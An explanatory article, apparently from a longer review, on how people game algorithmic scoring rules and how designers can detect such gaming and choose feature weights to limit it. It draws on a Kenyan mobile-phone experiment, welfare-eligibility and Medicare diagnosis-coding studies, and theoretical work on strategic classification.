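Few designers can run a 19-week experiment before publishing a rule. A cheaper method is to ask people to predict how others would respond. The researchers surveyed 158 workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk and 13 experts, such as researchers in relevant fields and Busara staff from outside the project. A typical question gave the usual number of texts per week and asked how many a person would send if each one earned 2 cents. Mechanical Turk workers earned a bonus for every answer within 25% of the experimental result.

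The correlation between the costs implied by the survey and those from the experiment was 0.30. Respondents rightly expected that texts sent would be easier to change than calls. But they rated texts received as slightly harder to change than calls made, while in the experiment texts received were 13 times easier. The survey costs also varied too little. For the seven features in the income and intelligence rules, the survey costs range from 3.8 to 5.9, while the experimental costs range from 0.035 to 3.5.

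How the team averaged the answers may explain some of this. They calculated a cost from each respondent's prediction and took the mean, treating a prediction of no change as a change of 0.001. One respondent who expected no extra texts therefore adds as much to the mean as 10,000 who expected ten. A median would have been less sensitive to such answers.

Even so, the survey was useful in one of two simulations. The researchers built rules from the survey costs and calculated how they would perform if people responded as they had in the experiment. For income, the error of a disclosed rule was $3.88 with the standard method, $3.64 with the survey costs and $3.59 with the experimental costs, so the survey achieved about four-fifths of the gain from the experiment. For intelligence, the survey costs made almost no difference. A rough idea of which features are easy to manipulate may be enough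 to avoid the worst rules, though two outcomes are weak evidence for this.

### The standard rule and the cost-aware rule

In the last phase of the experiment, the team compared two ways of learning a rule. The standard method was LASSO, a form of linear regression that penalizes the absolute size of the weights and so sets many of them to zero. LASSO assumes that people will keep behaving as they did in the control weeks.

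The other method, which the researchers call "strategy-robust", accounts for manipulation costs. For each candidate set of weights, it adds the shift those weights would cause to each person's usual behaviour. It then chooses the weights whose predictions from the shifted behaviour have the smallest average squared error. Because the designer does not know who is good at gaming, the method averages over random draws from the estimated distribution of gaming ability.

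The two methods produced these rules for income, in shillings:

- Standard: 301 + 0.625 × calls made − 0.395 × texts sent + 0.065 × texts received
- Cost-aware: 305 + 0.542 × calls made − 0.107 × texts sent − 0.121 × evening texts

The cost-aware rule put almost three-quarters less weight on texts sent, but only 13% less on calls, which are harder to manipulate. It dropped texts received and added evening texts sent or received, which are somewhat harder to manipulate.

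Each week, the team randomly assigned participants an outcome, one of the two methods, and either a hidden or a disclosed rule. Participants with a hidden rule saw only that they could earn up to 1,000 shillings if the app classified them as, for example, high earners. Those with a disclosed rule also saw how much each behaviour would earn or lose them, and could try out different amounts on a calculator.

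Seeing a rule helped participants game it. Across all the rules, 75% of the estimated changes in behaviour were in the direction the rule rewarded when participants could see it, compared with 39% when they could not. Under the disclosed standard rule for income, people sent about 17 fewer texts and made 14 more calls, but these estimates are imprecise (standard errors of 11 and 13). Dividing each behaviour's weight by its manipulation cost predicts 11 fewer texts and 1.3 more calls.

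The researchers measured each rule's error as the gap between what it paid people and what it should have paid them given their true outcomes. The table shows the square root of the average squared gap, in dollars, with standard errors in brackets.

| Outcome and condition | Standard rule | Cost-aware rule |
|---|---|---|
| All eight outcomes, rule hidden | 3.78 (0.08) | 3.71 (0.07) |
| All eight outcomes, rule disclosed | 4.64 (0.17) | 4.13 (0.13) |
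| Income only, rule hidden | 3.55 (0.25) | 3.53 (0.22) |
| Income only, rule disclosed | 3.68 (0.18) | 3.48 (0.20) |

With disclosed rules, the cost-aware method reduced the error by 11% across all outcomes (p = 0.021). For income alone, the reduction was 5% and not statistically significant (p = 0.495), which is unsurprising given only 90 weekly observations for one rule and 74 for the other. With hidden rules, the two methods performed about equally well.

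Disclosing the standard rule raised its error by 23% (standard error 5.9 percentage points). Switching to the cost-aware method and disclosing that rule would raise error by only 9.3% (standard error 4.2 points) relative to the hidden standard rule. The cost-aware rule's error was about 11% higher when disclosed than when hidden.

Some participants had already practised behaviours that later appeared in a rule, because the app had paid them for those behaviours in earlier weeks. Excluding these participants barely changed the results for disclosed rules, with errors of $4.68 for the standard method and $4.11 for the cost-aware one.

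### Removing the cheapest features

The researchers also tested what they call the "intuitive" approach, which removes the features that are easiest to manipulate. In one version, LASSO could choose only among features with manipulation costs above the 50th percentile, and in the other, only among those above the 75th.

No participant ever faced these rules. The team fitted them to data from the control weeks and used the estimated costs to simulate how people would have responded. The results, in dollars, are in the last table of the online appendix by Björkegren and colleagues:

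| Rule | Income, hidden | Income, disclosed | Intelligence, hidden | Intelligence, disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, all features allowed | 3.572 | 3.876 | 4.972 | 4.988 |
| Standard, only features above the 50th percentile | 3.602 | 3.602 | 4.991 | 4.991 |
| Standard, only features above the 75th percentile | 3.615 | 3.615 | 4.999 | 4.999 |
| Cost-aware, all features allowed | 3.584 | 3.591 | 4.973 | 4.975 |

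Removing the easily manipulated features made the rules practically immune to gaming. Their errors were identical whether the rules were hidden or disclosed, because the remaining features were too expensive for simulated participants to change.

Removal worked well for income. Excluding the half of the features that were easiest to manipulate increased the error by 3 cents when the rule was hidden and reduced it by 27 cents when the rule was disclosed. The cost-aware rule reduced the disclosed error by only 1 cent more. Removal therefore achieved about 96% of the cost-aware rule's improvement, and a designer would only need to know which features were easier to manipulate, not the exact cost of manipulating each one.

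For intelligence, removing easily manipulated features slightly increased the error. Gaming added less than 2 cents to the standard rule's error, while the excluded features reduced it by slightly more than that. When LASSO could use only the quarter of features that were costliest to manipulate, it selected none, so the resulting rule gave everyone the same prediction, with an error of $5.00. Even the best rule for intelligence had an error of $4.97, so phone data hardly helped to predict this outcome.

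The researchers conclude that removal discards useful information and that their own method does better. The simulations support this, but their method beats the milder version of removal by only 1 or 2 cents. The appendix gives no standard errors for these figures.

The test's design puts removal at a disadvantage. The researchers kept the LASSO penalty at the level that selects three features when all are available. LASSO is less likely to select weaker features at the same penalty, and a designer who had removed the strong ones would normally choose a new penalty. The researchers also scored every rule with the cost estimates that the cost-aware method used to choose its weights. If those estimates are wrong, the cost-aware rule could lose more than a rule that ignores them or one that uses them only to decide what to exclude.

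The cut-offs were also blunt. The median cost is roughly 30, so the milder version excluded calls made, at 0.48, along with texts sent, at 0.035. Yet the cost-aware income rule kept most of the weight on calls. Removing only the text counts would have been a more natural test, and the researchers did not report one. Because costs depend on the units of each feature, the percentiles are partly arbitrary too. The stricter version kept the number of calls lasting at least a minute, with an estimated cost of 395,022, although making a longer call can hardly be hundreds of thousands of times harder than making a call at all. (Another table in the appendix describes this feature as calls of at least an hour, which would be harder to fake.)

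The model can overestimate how much gaming will harm a standard rule. Across all eight outcomes, it predicted an error of $7.78 for the disclosed standard rules, but the actual error was $4.64. Its prediction for the cost-aware rules was much closer, at $4.02 against an actual $4.13. If the model also overestimates the harm to the standard income rule, removing features would help less than the table indicates. However, its prediction for the income rule used in the field was nearly right, at $3.70 against an actual $3.68.

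### How far the results carry

Phone use predicted income and intelligence poorly. A regression on ten phone features explained about 3% of the variation in either outcome. In the 2020 version, Björkegren and colleagues report that rules with three features explained 1.8% of the variation in income and 0.4% in intelligence when tested on people left out of the fitting. The researchers attribute this to a small, fairly uniform sample observed for a short time. Removing features that carry so little information cannot reduce accuracy much, so the experiment provides little evidence about the effect of removing a strong predictor.

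Other outcomes were much easier to predict, especially measures of phone use itself, such as the number of texts a person sent in the first week. The average gain from the cost-aware method was $0.51 over all eight outcomes but $0.19 for income. The researchers also favoured outcomes for which the two methods gave clearly different rules, a criterion not in their original plan. They acknowledge that this tends to select rules that are sensitive to gaming. The 11% improvement is therefore probably larger than a designer should expect for an outcome picked at random.

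Each rule used at most three features so that participants could read it on a small screen. A commercial credit score may use hundreds, so removing one might matter less because others could carry the same information. But borrowers would also have many more features to game.

Payments were small, capped at 1,000 shillings (about $10) a week and averaging between $3 and $4 under the disclosed rules. The average was close to the $4.80 of a typical digital loan in Kenya at the time, but far below what the swindler with 30 SIM cards took. The straight-line relation between payment and response held for offers of a few cents per action. With hundreds of dollars to gain, people might find it worthwhile to automate their texts. Each extra text would then be almost free, and the measured costs would be far too high.

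The fieldwork had some technical faults. The team lost several days of data in one week and excluded that week from the analysis. A programming error slightly distorted the assumed spread of gaming ability until the final week, and the researchers later found better cost estimates than those they had used for the rules. They calculate that the median cost-aware rule in the field still achieved 90% of the improvement they would expect from a corrected rule.

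## Detecting manipulation in data already collected

A designer who cannot run an experiment like the one in Kenya can look for signs of gaming in existing records. The five methods below need different kinds of data. Some identify the features that agents manipulate, which a designer needs to know before removing one. Others show only who is gaming, which helps auditors decide whom to check.

| Method | Records it needs | What it can identify |
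|---|---|---|
| Checking reports item by item | Agents' reports and an independent check of the same facts | Features, and the agents who misreport them |
| Looking for bunching at a threshold | Scores and the cut-off | Times and places with gaming, but not the feature |
| Tracing the effects of a reported feature | Reports, a later outcome, and similar records from agents with no reason to lie | Features and agents |
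| Ranking agents on similar cases | Reports from several agents and the characteristics of their cases | Agents |
| Refitting the rule as agents respond | Features and outcomes under successive rules | Features |

### Checking reports item by item

The most direct method is to compare what agents report with what an inspector finds. Oportunidades, a Mexican anti-poverty programme, asked families about their homes and possessions to decide who was eligible. According to the Wilson Center, a Washington research institute, families who qualified then answered a second questionnaire and received a home visit to verify their answers. *Deception and Misreporting in a Social Program* (Martinelli and Parker, 2009) compares the original answers with what the visitors found. The economist Blattman relays some of the results, from more than 100,000 people who applied in 2002, in *On the Top Ten list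 of things I wish I'd thought of*.

| Item | False report | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Car | Owners said they had none | 83% |
| Video recorder | Owners said they had none | 80% |
| Phone | Owners said they had none | 73% |
| Washing machine | Owners said they had none | 53% |
| Toilet | People without one said they had one | 39% |
| Tap water | People without it said they had it | 32% |
| Refrigerator | People without one said they had one | 12% |

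Falsely denying that it owns a car makes a family look poorer, which helps its application. Falsely claiming to have a toilet makes the family look richer, so it is not gaming. Martinelli and Parker attribute such claims to embarrassment. They also found that larger benefits encouraged people to deny possessions and discouraged them from claiming things they lacked. Honest mistakes should not depend on the size of the benefit, so this pattern is better evidence of gaming than the mismatches themselves.

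Some of the mismatches are probably mistakes. Silverio Murillo describes a survey in which 21.5% of couples disagreed about whether they owned a refrigerator. A reader of Blattman's blog suggested that applicants who used a communal toilet might have said they had a toilet because they had access to it.

The method assumes that the visit reveals the truth and that the visited families are typical of applicants. The second assumption is doubtful here, because only families who had qualified received a visit. Suppose that 100 applicants own cars and 40 of them deny it. If all 40 qualify but only 8 of the 60 honest owners do, the visitors will find 48 car owners, of whom 83% lied, whereas only 40% of all the car-owning applicants did. Visiting a random sample of all applicants would avoid this problem.

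An item can also have a high rate of false reports but do little harm. If 2% of applicants own a car and every owner denies it, only 2% of the records are wrong.

### Looking for bunching at a threshold

A threshold gives agents just outside it a strong reason to move just inside, and no reason to go further. In the school example with a threshold of 150 books, every family that started with 101 to 149 books ends up with exactly 150. A histogram of book counts would show a spike at 150 and a gap just below it.

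Researchers measure such a spike by fitting a smooth curve to the part of the distribution away from the threshold, using it to estimate how many agents would be near the threshold without gaming, and counting the excess. Nguyen (2023) did this for a programme with an income limit and found that 1–2% of the population probably understated their income to get under it. If the programme had accepted them all, they would have made up 8–18% of its participants.

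A simpler test compares the number of agents just above and just below the threshold. *Manipulation of Social Program Eligibility* (Camacho and Conover, 2010) applied it to Colombia's Census of the Poor, which scored each family from 0 (poorest) to 100 based on its housing, utilities, education and demographics. Urban families who scored 47 or less could get subsidised health insurance and, later, other benefits. Municipal officials conducted the interviews and processed the answers. The data covered about 18 million people in urban areas between 1994 and 2003.

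From 1994 to 1997, the number of families changed little at the threshold, with yearly estimates of the drop between 0.02 and 0.08. Some time after July 1997, the national planning agency explained the scoring formula to municipal officials. The estimated drop grew to 0.87 in 1998 and peaked at 1.68 in 2001.

The test assumes that without gaming, the number of families would change smoothly around the threshold. Camacho and Conover checked several other explanations for the drop:

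- The formula might produce more scores just below 47 than just above it. They counted the roughly 16 billion possible combinations of answers and found no jump at 47.
- A recession in 1999 might have changed the distribution. But national household surveys from 1993, 1997 and 2003, in which people had no reason to lie, showed no jump either.
- Officials might have become better at finding poor families. But the number of interviews in poorer and richer neighbourhoods stayed fairly constant, apart from peaks around elections.

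Bunching shows that someone is gaming the score, but not which features they are changing. Camacho and Conover recalculated each score from the recorded answers. Most matched the recorded score, so the cheats had usually changed the answers instead of overwriting the final score. They then searched for families in the same municipality and month whose results were identical on all four parts of the formula. In the places with the most repeats, they found about 415,000 people with suspiciously similar answers. Of these, 97% scored below 47, compared with half of the people in the 1993 household survey.

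One municipality recorded interviews with about 45,000 people on a single day, and all of them scored 31. A bunching test would miss them because 31 is far below the threshold. When agents choose scores this far below the threshold, the drop at the threshold understates gaming. Camacho and Conover roughly estimate that officials or others changed the scores of three million people, a third of the number who should have qualified.

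Differences between municipalities suggest that politicians were responsible for some of this. In the six months before a mayoral election, the drop was larger where the previous election had been close. A one-standard-deviation increase in political competition was associated with a drop 0.18 standard deviations larger, although this estimate comes from only 132 observations. Camacho and Conover found no such relation in the preceding six months or in the same months a year earlier. They also mention stories of families gaming the score themselves by hiding possessions and borrowing children for the interview.

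The test works only if agents know where the threshold is. Colombia introduced a new formula in 2003 and kept it secret. J-PAL, an anti-poverty research centre, reports that Indonesia has never published the formula it applied to its 2015 census of 25 million households. Families who do not know the formula may still hide a motorbike, but they cannot aim for a particular score, so their misreporting produces no spike in scores near the threshold.

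Bunching can also be brief. Nguyen found that it fell by 87% towards the end of the programme's first five-year phase and returned when the eligibility rules changed. Bunching alone cannot be used to tell misreporting from genuine changes in income, since some families may turn down work to stay below a limit.

### Tracing the effects of a reported feature

The method of Zapzalka and colleagues estimates what share of the agents who report a feature do not have it. Having a job makes a borrower more likely to repay a loan, but falsely claiming to have one does not. So if many borrowers lie about having a job, reported employment will predict repayment less well than actual employment does.

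Suppose a lender has records from before borrowers had any reason to lie. They show that 10% of borrowers with jobs default, compared with 30% of otherwise similar borrowers without jobs. The lender then starts to reward employment. Now 14% of borrowers who report a job default, and still 30% of those who report none. The gap has shrunk from 20 percentage points to 16, so the share of false reports is

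(20 − 16) / 20 = 20%

Suppose 100 borrowers report a job and 80 of them have one. Of those 80, 8 will default. Of the 20 who lied, 6 will default, making 14 defaults in total.

A lender that only counted how many people report a job would get a different answer. Suppose 50 of every 100 borrowers used to report one and now 75 do. If 20% of the 75 are lying, 15 reports are false and 60 are true, so 10 of the 25 extra reports reflect real new jobs. Borrowers with new jobs default as rarely as other workers, so they do not shrink the gap in default rates.

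In practice, borrowers with and without jobs also differ in other ways, and a job may matter more for some than for others. The full method deals with this in four steps.

1. In the clean records, estimate how the real feature affects a later outcome for agents with given characteristics, such as age and education.
2. In the suspect records, estimate the apparent effect of the reported feature in the same way.
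3. Average both effects over the agents who reported the feature, and subtract the second average from the first.
4. Divide the result by the effect from the clean records, averaged over the agents who did not report the feature. They stand in for the liars, who do not have the feature either.

This gives the right answer under four main assumptions:

- Agents lie only in the direction that benefits them.
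- Among cases without the feature, false reports fall at random.
- The designer knows every characteristic that affects both the feature and the outcome.
- The real feature has the same effect in the clean and suspect records.

The second assumption fails if the borrowers who lie are mostly people who would have repaid anyway. These borrowers will look like people with jobs, so the estimate will be too low.

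The method also needs a feature with a substantial effect, because the last step divides by that effect. In the example, an error of 1 point in the new gap changes the estimate by 5 points. If a job lowered the default rate by only 2 points, the same error would change the estimate by 50 points. The method cannot work for a feature with no effect, such as unread books.

Zapzalka and colleagues first tested the method on simulated loan applications, using the characteristics of 30,000 real credit card customers. They made 20% of the employment reports false and repeated each simulation 100 times. The average estimate stayed close to 20% regardless of how many applicants genuinely changed their employment status. Another method, which compared how often different agents reported the feature, was accurate only when nobody genuinely changed it. An anomaly detector, which looks for unusual records,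 gave about the same estimate whatever the true rate was, because the false records looked plausible.

They then applied the method to Medicare, the US health insurance programme for older people, in which private insurers receive more money for patients with certain diagnoses. The clean records came from patients whom the government insured directly, and the suspect records came from 166,539 people who had switched to a private insurer. The outcome was death during the year. As a check, the researchers included two diagnoses that did not affect payments, so insurers had no reason to invent them.

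| Diagnosis | Affects payment? | Estimated share of false reports | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delirium and encephalopathy | No | −1.1% | −10.1% to 6.4% |
| Fluid or air around the lungs | No | −1.8% | −7.4% to 1.2% |
| Protein-calorie malnutrition | Yes | 16.5% | 5.4% to 24.1% |
| Metastatic cancer and acute leukaemia | Yes | 14.8% | 3.2% to 24.8% |
| Paralysis of one side of the body | Yes | 21.4% | 2.6% to 31.1% |
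| Heart attack | Yes | 8.7% | −3.9% to 19.8% |

Four of the eight payment diagnoses analysed had estimates clearly above zero. The method can also compare agents, in this case the four largest insurers and all the others combined as a fifth. For metastatic cancer, the estimate was clearly above zero for two of the five.

The near-zero estimates for the two other diagnoses support the method, but this is a small check, and one interval extends above 6%. The high estimates could also have arisen if privately insured people with cancer were less likely to die of it than similar people with government insurance, perhaps because they received better care. The method would then count some real cases as false.

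### Ranking agents on similar cases

Without clean records, a designer may still be able to work out which agents game more than others. Chang, Warrenburg and colleagues (2024), in *Who's Gaming the System?*, model an insurer that decides what share of its patients to report as having a diagnosis. A higher share brings more money, but exaggeration has a cost, which the model multiplies by a number λ that differs between insurers. A low λ means that the insurer is more willing to game. In the paper's example, the payment equals the reported share and the cost is λ times the square of the exaggeration, so the insurer's best response is

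reported share = true share + 1 / (2λ)

| | True share | λ | Reported share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insurer A | 5% | 10 | 10% |
| Insurer B | 12% | 30 | 13.7% |

Insurer B reports more diagnoses, but insurer A exaggerates three times as much. The government sees only the reported shares, so it cannot calculate λ for either insurer. Insurer B could have healthy patients and be inventing most of their diagnoses. But the government can rank the two insurers if it can estimate what each would report about the same patients. For insurer A's patients, insurer B would report 6.7% instead of 10%. Chang and colleagues prove that whichever insurer would report more about the same patients has the lower λ.

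To apply this, they train a model to predict a diagnosis from a patient's characteristics and insurer. They then keep the patients the same, switch the insurer, and record how much the predicted share changes. Repeating this for every pair of insurers gives a ranking.

The ranking is right if all insurers face the same payments and the same basic costs, and each has some patients of every kind. The data must also include every characteristic that affects both a patient's choice of insurer and the diagnosis, and insurers must report those characteristics truthfully. Finally, any remaining difference between insurers must come from gaming.

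The researchers tested the method on simulated data with 20 agents. When the agents' populations differed strongly, seven audits guided by the best version of the method caught 86% of the five worst offenders on average, compared with 52% for an anomaly detector. When the populations were alike, the two methods did about equally well. When populations differed most, auditing the agents with the highest payments did worse than choosing at random, because in the simulation the agents most willing to game had the healthiest populations.

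The evidence from real data is weak. Chang and colleagues treated each US state as an agent and used a sample of 37,893 Medicare patients to rank the states by how readily their healthcare providers diagnosed diabetes. They compared the ranking with 104 statistics about each state's healthcare. The strongest positive correlation, 0.29 (p = 0.036), was with the share of for-profit providers among outpatient physical therapy and speech pathology services. The next strongest, 0.27 (p = 0.053), was with the ratio of for-profit to non-profit hospitals. These results fit the suspicion that for-profit providers game more, but even if none of the 104 statistics were related to the ranking, about five would have p-values below 0.05 by chance.

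The method identifies agents, not features, because the designer must choose the feature in advance. It ranks the agents but does not estimate how much any of them games, so some agent will come first even if all are honest.

### Learning from agents' responses

*Gaming Helps! Learning from Strategic Interactions in Natural Dynamics* (Bechavod, Ligett and colleagues, 2021) shows how a designer can learn which features affect the outcome by observing outcomes after agents respond to a rule. In its example, a university's records show that students do better if they had good grades at school and if their parents drove an expensive car to the visit day. If the university rewards grades, applicants study more and then do better at university, whereas if it rewards cars, applicants rent them and do no better. Cars then become a worse predictor, so the university gives them less weight when it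 refits its rule.

Suppose a student's later success always equals their grade. In past records, the grade also equaled the value of the student's car, with both measured in points. A rule with a weight of 0.5 on each feature fits these records perfectly, but so does any other pair of weights that adds up to 1. The next year, every applicant rents a better car, which raises the car's value by 2 points. The rule with equal weights now predicts success 1 point too high for everyone. The only weights that fit both the old and new records are 1 for grades and 0 for cars.

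In the general model, the designer publishes a linear rule, and each agent changes the one feature that raises its score most for its budget. The designer records the agents' new feature values and true outcomes, refits the rule to all the data so far, and repeats this with a new group of agents. Bechavod and colleagues prove that the estimate of a feature's weight becomes more accurate as more agents change that feature.

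If agents never change a feature, the designer may never learn whether it matters. Suppose two features have true weights of 1 and 2 and are equally hard to change, and all agents start at zero on both. If the first rule gives more weight to the first feature, agents change only that one. The designer can then learn from the data that its weight is 1, but cannot learn the weight of the second. A common approach is to choose the smallest weights that fit the data, which gives the second feature a weight of 0. Agents then keep changing only the first feature, so the designer never learns that the second matters twice as much.

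Bechavod and colleagues propose putting a large weight on features that agents have not yet changed whenever the data don't determine those features' weights. They reject the simpler plan of testing one feature at a time, because a bank would not want to ignore most of what it knows about its customers. But their own solution can also produce bad decisions while the designer is learning, since a university might spend a year choosing students largely by their cars.

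The method assumes that agents really change their features. If applicants forge their grades instead of studying, they do no better at university, and the designer may wrongly conclude that studying does not matter. The method also assumes that the designer sees every agent's outcome, whereas a bank never learns whether the people it turned down would have repaid. The paper proves its results for a linear model and does not test them on real data.

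### Differences that look the same in the records

Suppose one insurer reports diabetes in 15% of its patients and another in 10%, although the two groups have the same ages and past diagnoses. The first insurer may be inventing cases, its patients may be sicker in ways the records do not show, or its doctors may test more people and find real cases that the other insurer misses. The ranking method gives the same result in all three situations.

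Tracing the effects of a diagnosis can help separate invented cases from real ones, but it can mistake real cases for invented ones if extra testing finds milder cases. Suppose a diagnosis raises the risk of death by 10 percentage points in the clean records. If half of an insurer's cases are as serious as those in the clean records and the other half are real but milder, raising the risk by only 4 points, the average increase is 7 points. The method would then estimate that 30% of the diagnoses are false, even though all of them are true.

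Such errors could lead auditors to accuse honest agents who serve sicker people or diagnose them more carefully. Chang and colleagues recommend first running their method alongside existing audits without acting on its results.

Records of past behaviour also contain little information about how easily agents can manipulate features they have had no reason to change. A feature with a weight of zero will show no sign of manipulation even if it is very easy to manipulate, and agents may start to game it once a refitted rule gives it some weight. The payments in the Kenyan experiment avoided this problem.

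## Removing a feature compared with giving it less weight

A designer who has found a manipulable feature can remove it, which is the same as setting its weight to zero, or keep it at a lower weight. Zero is almost never the best weight if the designer can set every weight separately and knows how agents will respond. Removal becomes more attractive when the designer has less control over the weights or knows less about how much effort or money manipulation takes.

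### Gaming that everyone does equally

In the school example, gaming that raised every score by the same known amount cost no accuracy, because the school could subtract that amount from the intercept. *Scoring Strategic Agents* (Ball, 2019) shows that this also works when agents shift different features, as long as the shifts add the same total to every score. If two features each have a weight of 1, half the agents might shift the first by 2 and the other half shift the second by 2, and the designer can still subtract 2 from everyone. But such a balance is unlikely. Ball assumes that agents who find one feature easy to game are no worse than others at gaming the rest, since some skills help with all of them. Under that assumption, inflation is unequal whenever agents differ in their ability to game any feature that counts toward the score. Adjusting the intercept then cancels only the average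 inflation, and the differences between agents remain as manipulation noise.

### A worked example

Suppose the outcome equals a feature plus unpredictable noise, so the best fit to past data gives the feature a weight of 1. The feature has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. Half the agents cannot game it, and the other half shift it by 4 times its weight (a manipulation cost of 1/4). Gaming ability is unrelated to the feature's true value.

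At a weight of *w*, gaming adds *w* × 4*w* = 4*w*² to a gamer's score. The average over all agents is 2*w*², and the designer subtracts this through the intercept. Gamers' scores are then 2*w*² too high and everyone else's are 2*w*² too low, so manipulation noise adds (2*w*²)² = 4*w*⁴ to the average squared error. Moving the weight away from 1 also loses some of the feature's information, which adds (*w* − 1)². Compared with a rule that nobody games, the total is

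excess error = (*w* − 1)² + 4*w*⁴

| Weight | Information lost | Manipulation noise | Excess error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (best fit to past data) | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 0.42 | 0.34 | 0.12 | 0.46 |
| 0.1 | 0.81 | 0.0004 | 0.81 |
| 0 (removal) | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Removing the feature gives an excess error of 1, compared with 4 for keeping its full weight. A weight of 0.42 is best, with less than half the excess error of removal.

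The last two rows show why zero is not the best weight. Raising the weight from 0 to 0.1 recovers almost a fifth of the feature's information and adds hardly any noise. A small weight gives agents little reason to game, and whatever gaming remains has little effect on the score. The noise therefore grows with the fourth power of the weight, while the information lost starts falling straight away. This is true however easy the feature is to manipulate, although the benefit of keeping it shrinks:

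| Gamers' shift | Best weight | Excess error at best weight | Excess error after removal | Excess error at full weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 × *w* | 0.77 | 0.14 | 1 | 0.25 |
| 4 × *w* | 0.42 | 0.46 | 1 | 4 |
| 20 × *w* | 0.16 | 0.77 | 1 | 100 |
| 200 × *w* | 0.04 | 0.95 | 1 | 10,000 |

Removing the most manipulable feature in the table is only about 5% worse than giving it the best possible weight, and it is safer. When gamers shift the feature by 4 times its weight, any weight up to 0.69 beats removal, so the designer has plenty of room for error. When they shift it by 200 times its weight, any weight above 0.06 is worse than removal, and a weight of 0.1 gives an excess error of 1.81. The Kenyan simulations fit this pattern, since removing the half of the features that were cheaper to manipulate came within a cent of the cost-aware rule for income.

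Still, a designer who can set each weight freely and knows how agents will respond needs a reason besides accuracy to remove a feature. One possible reason is to reduce the effort that agents waste on gaming. In the example, each gamer wastes ½ × ¼ × (4*w*)² = 2*w*² in effort, which averages *w*² over all agents. If the designer counts this average equally with prediction error, the best weight falls from 0.42 to 0.34. It stays above zero because wasted effort is also tiny at small weights.

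### Refitting the rule after agents respond

A designer who does not know how well agents can game a feature might refit the rule to the data agents submit. In the worked example, gaming at a weight of 1 raises the feature's variance from 1 to 5, so least squares on the new data gives a weight of 1/5. Once the designer publishes that weight, agents almost stop gaming, and the next refit gives 0.86, followed by 0.25. The swings slowly shrink, and the weight settles at 0.5, where least squares on the gamed data returns the weight already in use.

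Frankel and Kartik (2019), in *Improving Information from Manipulable Data*, call such a weight a *fixed point*. They prove that the designer can predict more accurately by committing to a lower weight that is still above zero. In their main example, where gaming ability varies less than in the example above, refitting settles at a weight of 0.68, but the best weight is 0.59.

The fixed-point weight already fits the data that agents submit. Lowering it slightly therefore barely worsens the fit, but it makes agents game less, which makes the feature more informative. The gain outweighs the loss until the weight has fallen some way below the fixed point.

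The designer must then avoid refitting the rule. In the worked example, after the designer publishes a weight of 0.42, the new data support a weight of 0.59. Switching to 0.59 would reduce the excess error from 0.46 to 0.41 if agents did not change their behavior. Once they respond to the higher weight, the excess error rises to 0.65.

Refitting the rule provides most of the benefit. In the worked example, refitting reduces the excess error from 4 to 0.5, and committing to the best weight reduces it only slightly more, to 0.46. Frankel and Kartik show that when gaming ability is unrelated to the feature's true value, the best weight is always at least 79% of the fixed-point weight. They also note that a rule at the fixed point always predicts better than one that ignores the feature. So with a single feature, even a designer who cannot commit to a low weight should keep the feature.

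The designer may instead need a weight above 1 when the agents with the lowest true values game the most. In Frankel and Kartik's example, online sellers who buy fake reviews may also cut corners on their products. The fake reviews then push the ratings of good and bad sellers closer together, and the larger weight spreads them out again. Suppose a seller raises its rating by 0.16*w* less for each extra unit of true quality. At a weight of 1.25, that is 0.2 less, so a difference of 1 in quality appears as a difference of 0.8 in ratings. Multiplying by 1.25 restores the difference to 1.

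In the same setting, Frankel and Kartik found cases where the fixed point of repeated refitting is hardly better than removing the feature, although the best committed weight is nearly perfect. The best weight is positive in these cases too.

The argument for a low weight also assumes that the designer does not value gaming ability itself. A college might value it, because students who can learn how to pass a test may do well in later courses. If gaming ability makes up a large enough part of what the designer wants to predict, the best weight is above the fixed point.

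### Moving weight between features

When a rule uses several features, its designer can shift weight from those with the most manipulation noise to those with the least. Ball proves that if each feature equals the outcome plus an independent error, the best rule gives every feature a positive weight. A feature gets more weight if it is more accurate or if agents are more alike in their ability to game it.

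In Ball's main example, the two features are equally accurate, and the best fit to ungamed data gives each a weight of 1/3. If gaming ability varies twice as much on the second feature as on the first, solving Ball's equations gives weights of 0.33 and 0.26. The second feature loses about a fifth of its weight, while the first feature's weight barely changes because it partly compensates for the reduced weight on the second. The average squared error is 0.375, compared with 0.395 if the designer leaves both weights at 1/3. Removing the second feature and choosing the best weight for the first gives 0.544, which is much worse than leaving both weights unchanged. Even if gaming ability varied 20 times as much on the second feature, its best weight would still be 0.08.

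Often, one organisation calculates a score and another uses it to make decisions, as with credit-scoring companies and lenders. If a credit-scoring company shrinks all its weights by the same proportion, a lender who knows this can scale the scores back up. Agents expect this, so they game the score as much as before.

Ball shows that the company can still improve the lender's decisions by giving some features less weight than the best fit to the gamed data would, and others more, so that the score remains correct on average. The lender sees only the total, so it cannot undo the change. Compared with that best fit, the largest reductions in weight are for accurate features that are gamed very unequally. Accurate features would otherwise have large weights, which encourage gaming. With a single feature, the company cannot shift weight to another, so a linear score is no better than giving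 the lender the feature itself.

Frankel and Kartik suggest that if borrowers can more easily change how much of their credit limit they use than the length of their credit history, a credit score should give the history more weight than the best fit to current data implies.

### Removal as a way to commit

Not collecting a feature commits a designer more firmly than promising to give it little weight, because the designer can break the promise but cannot use data that was never collected. Braverman and Garg (2020) show a related problem for rules that accept or reject people in *The Role of Randomness and Noise in Strategic Classification*. A designer can reduce gaming by accepting people at random, with a probability that rises so gradually with the feature that a small shift is not worth making. But once everyone reports honestly, the designer would do better to switch to a sharp threshold,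 so people have reason to doubt that the gradual rule will last.

They suggest instead limiting what the designer sees. Removing the feature is the extreme form of this restriction. In one of their examples, a designer who sees only a noisy version of the feature makes fewer errors than one who sees it exactly. They argue that institutions will find it easier to restrict information in advance than to ignore useful information they already have.

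This does not justify removal when a linear score uses a single feature, because the fixed point is better than removal even without commitment, but it can when there are several features. Ball gives an example with two features whose errors are correlated. The second feature is useful mainly for correcting the first, so the best fit to ungamed data gives it a negative weight. The weights are 2.33 and −0.67 on ungamed data, and 1.195 and −0.097 at the fixed point, where the average squared error is 4.317.

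Suppose the designer never collects the second feature. Under the same equations, the weight on the first feature settles at 1.180 and the error falls to 4.282. The second feature had made the first more useful, which raised the first feature's weight and encouraged agents to game it. Losing the second feature's correction reduces accuracy by less than the extra gaming did. The improvement is under 1%, but it shows that a designer who cannot commit may predict better with less data.

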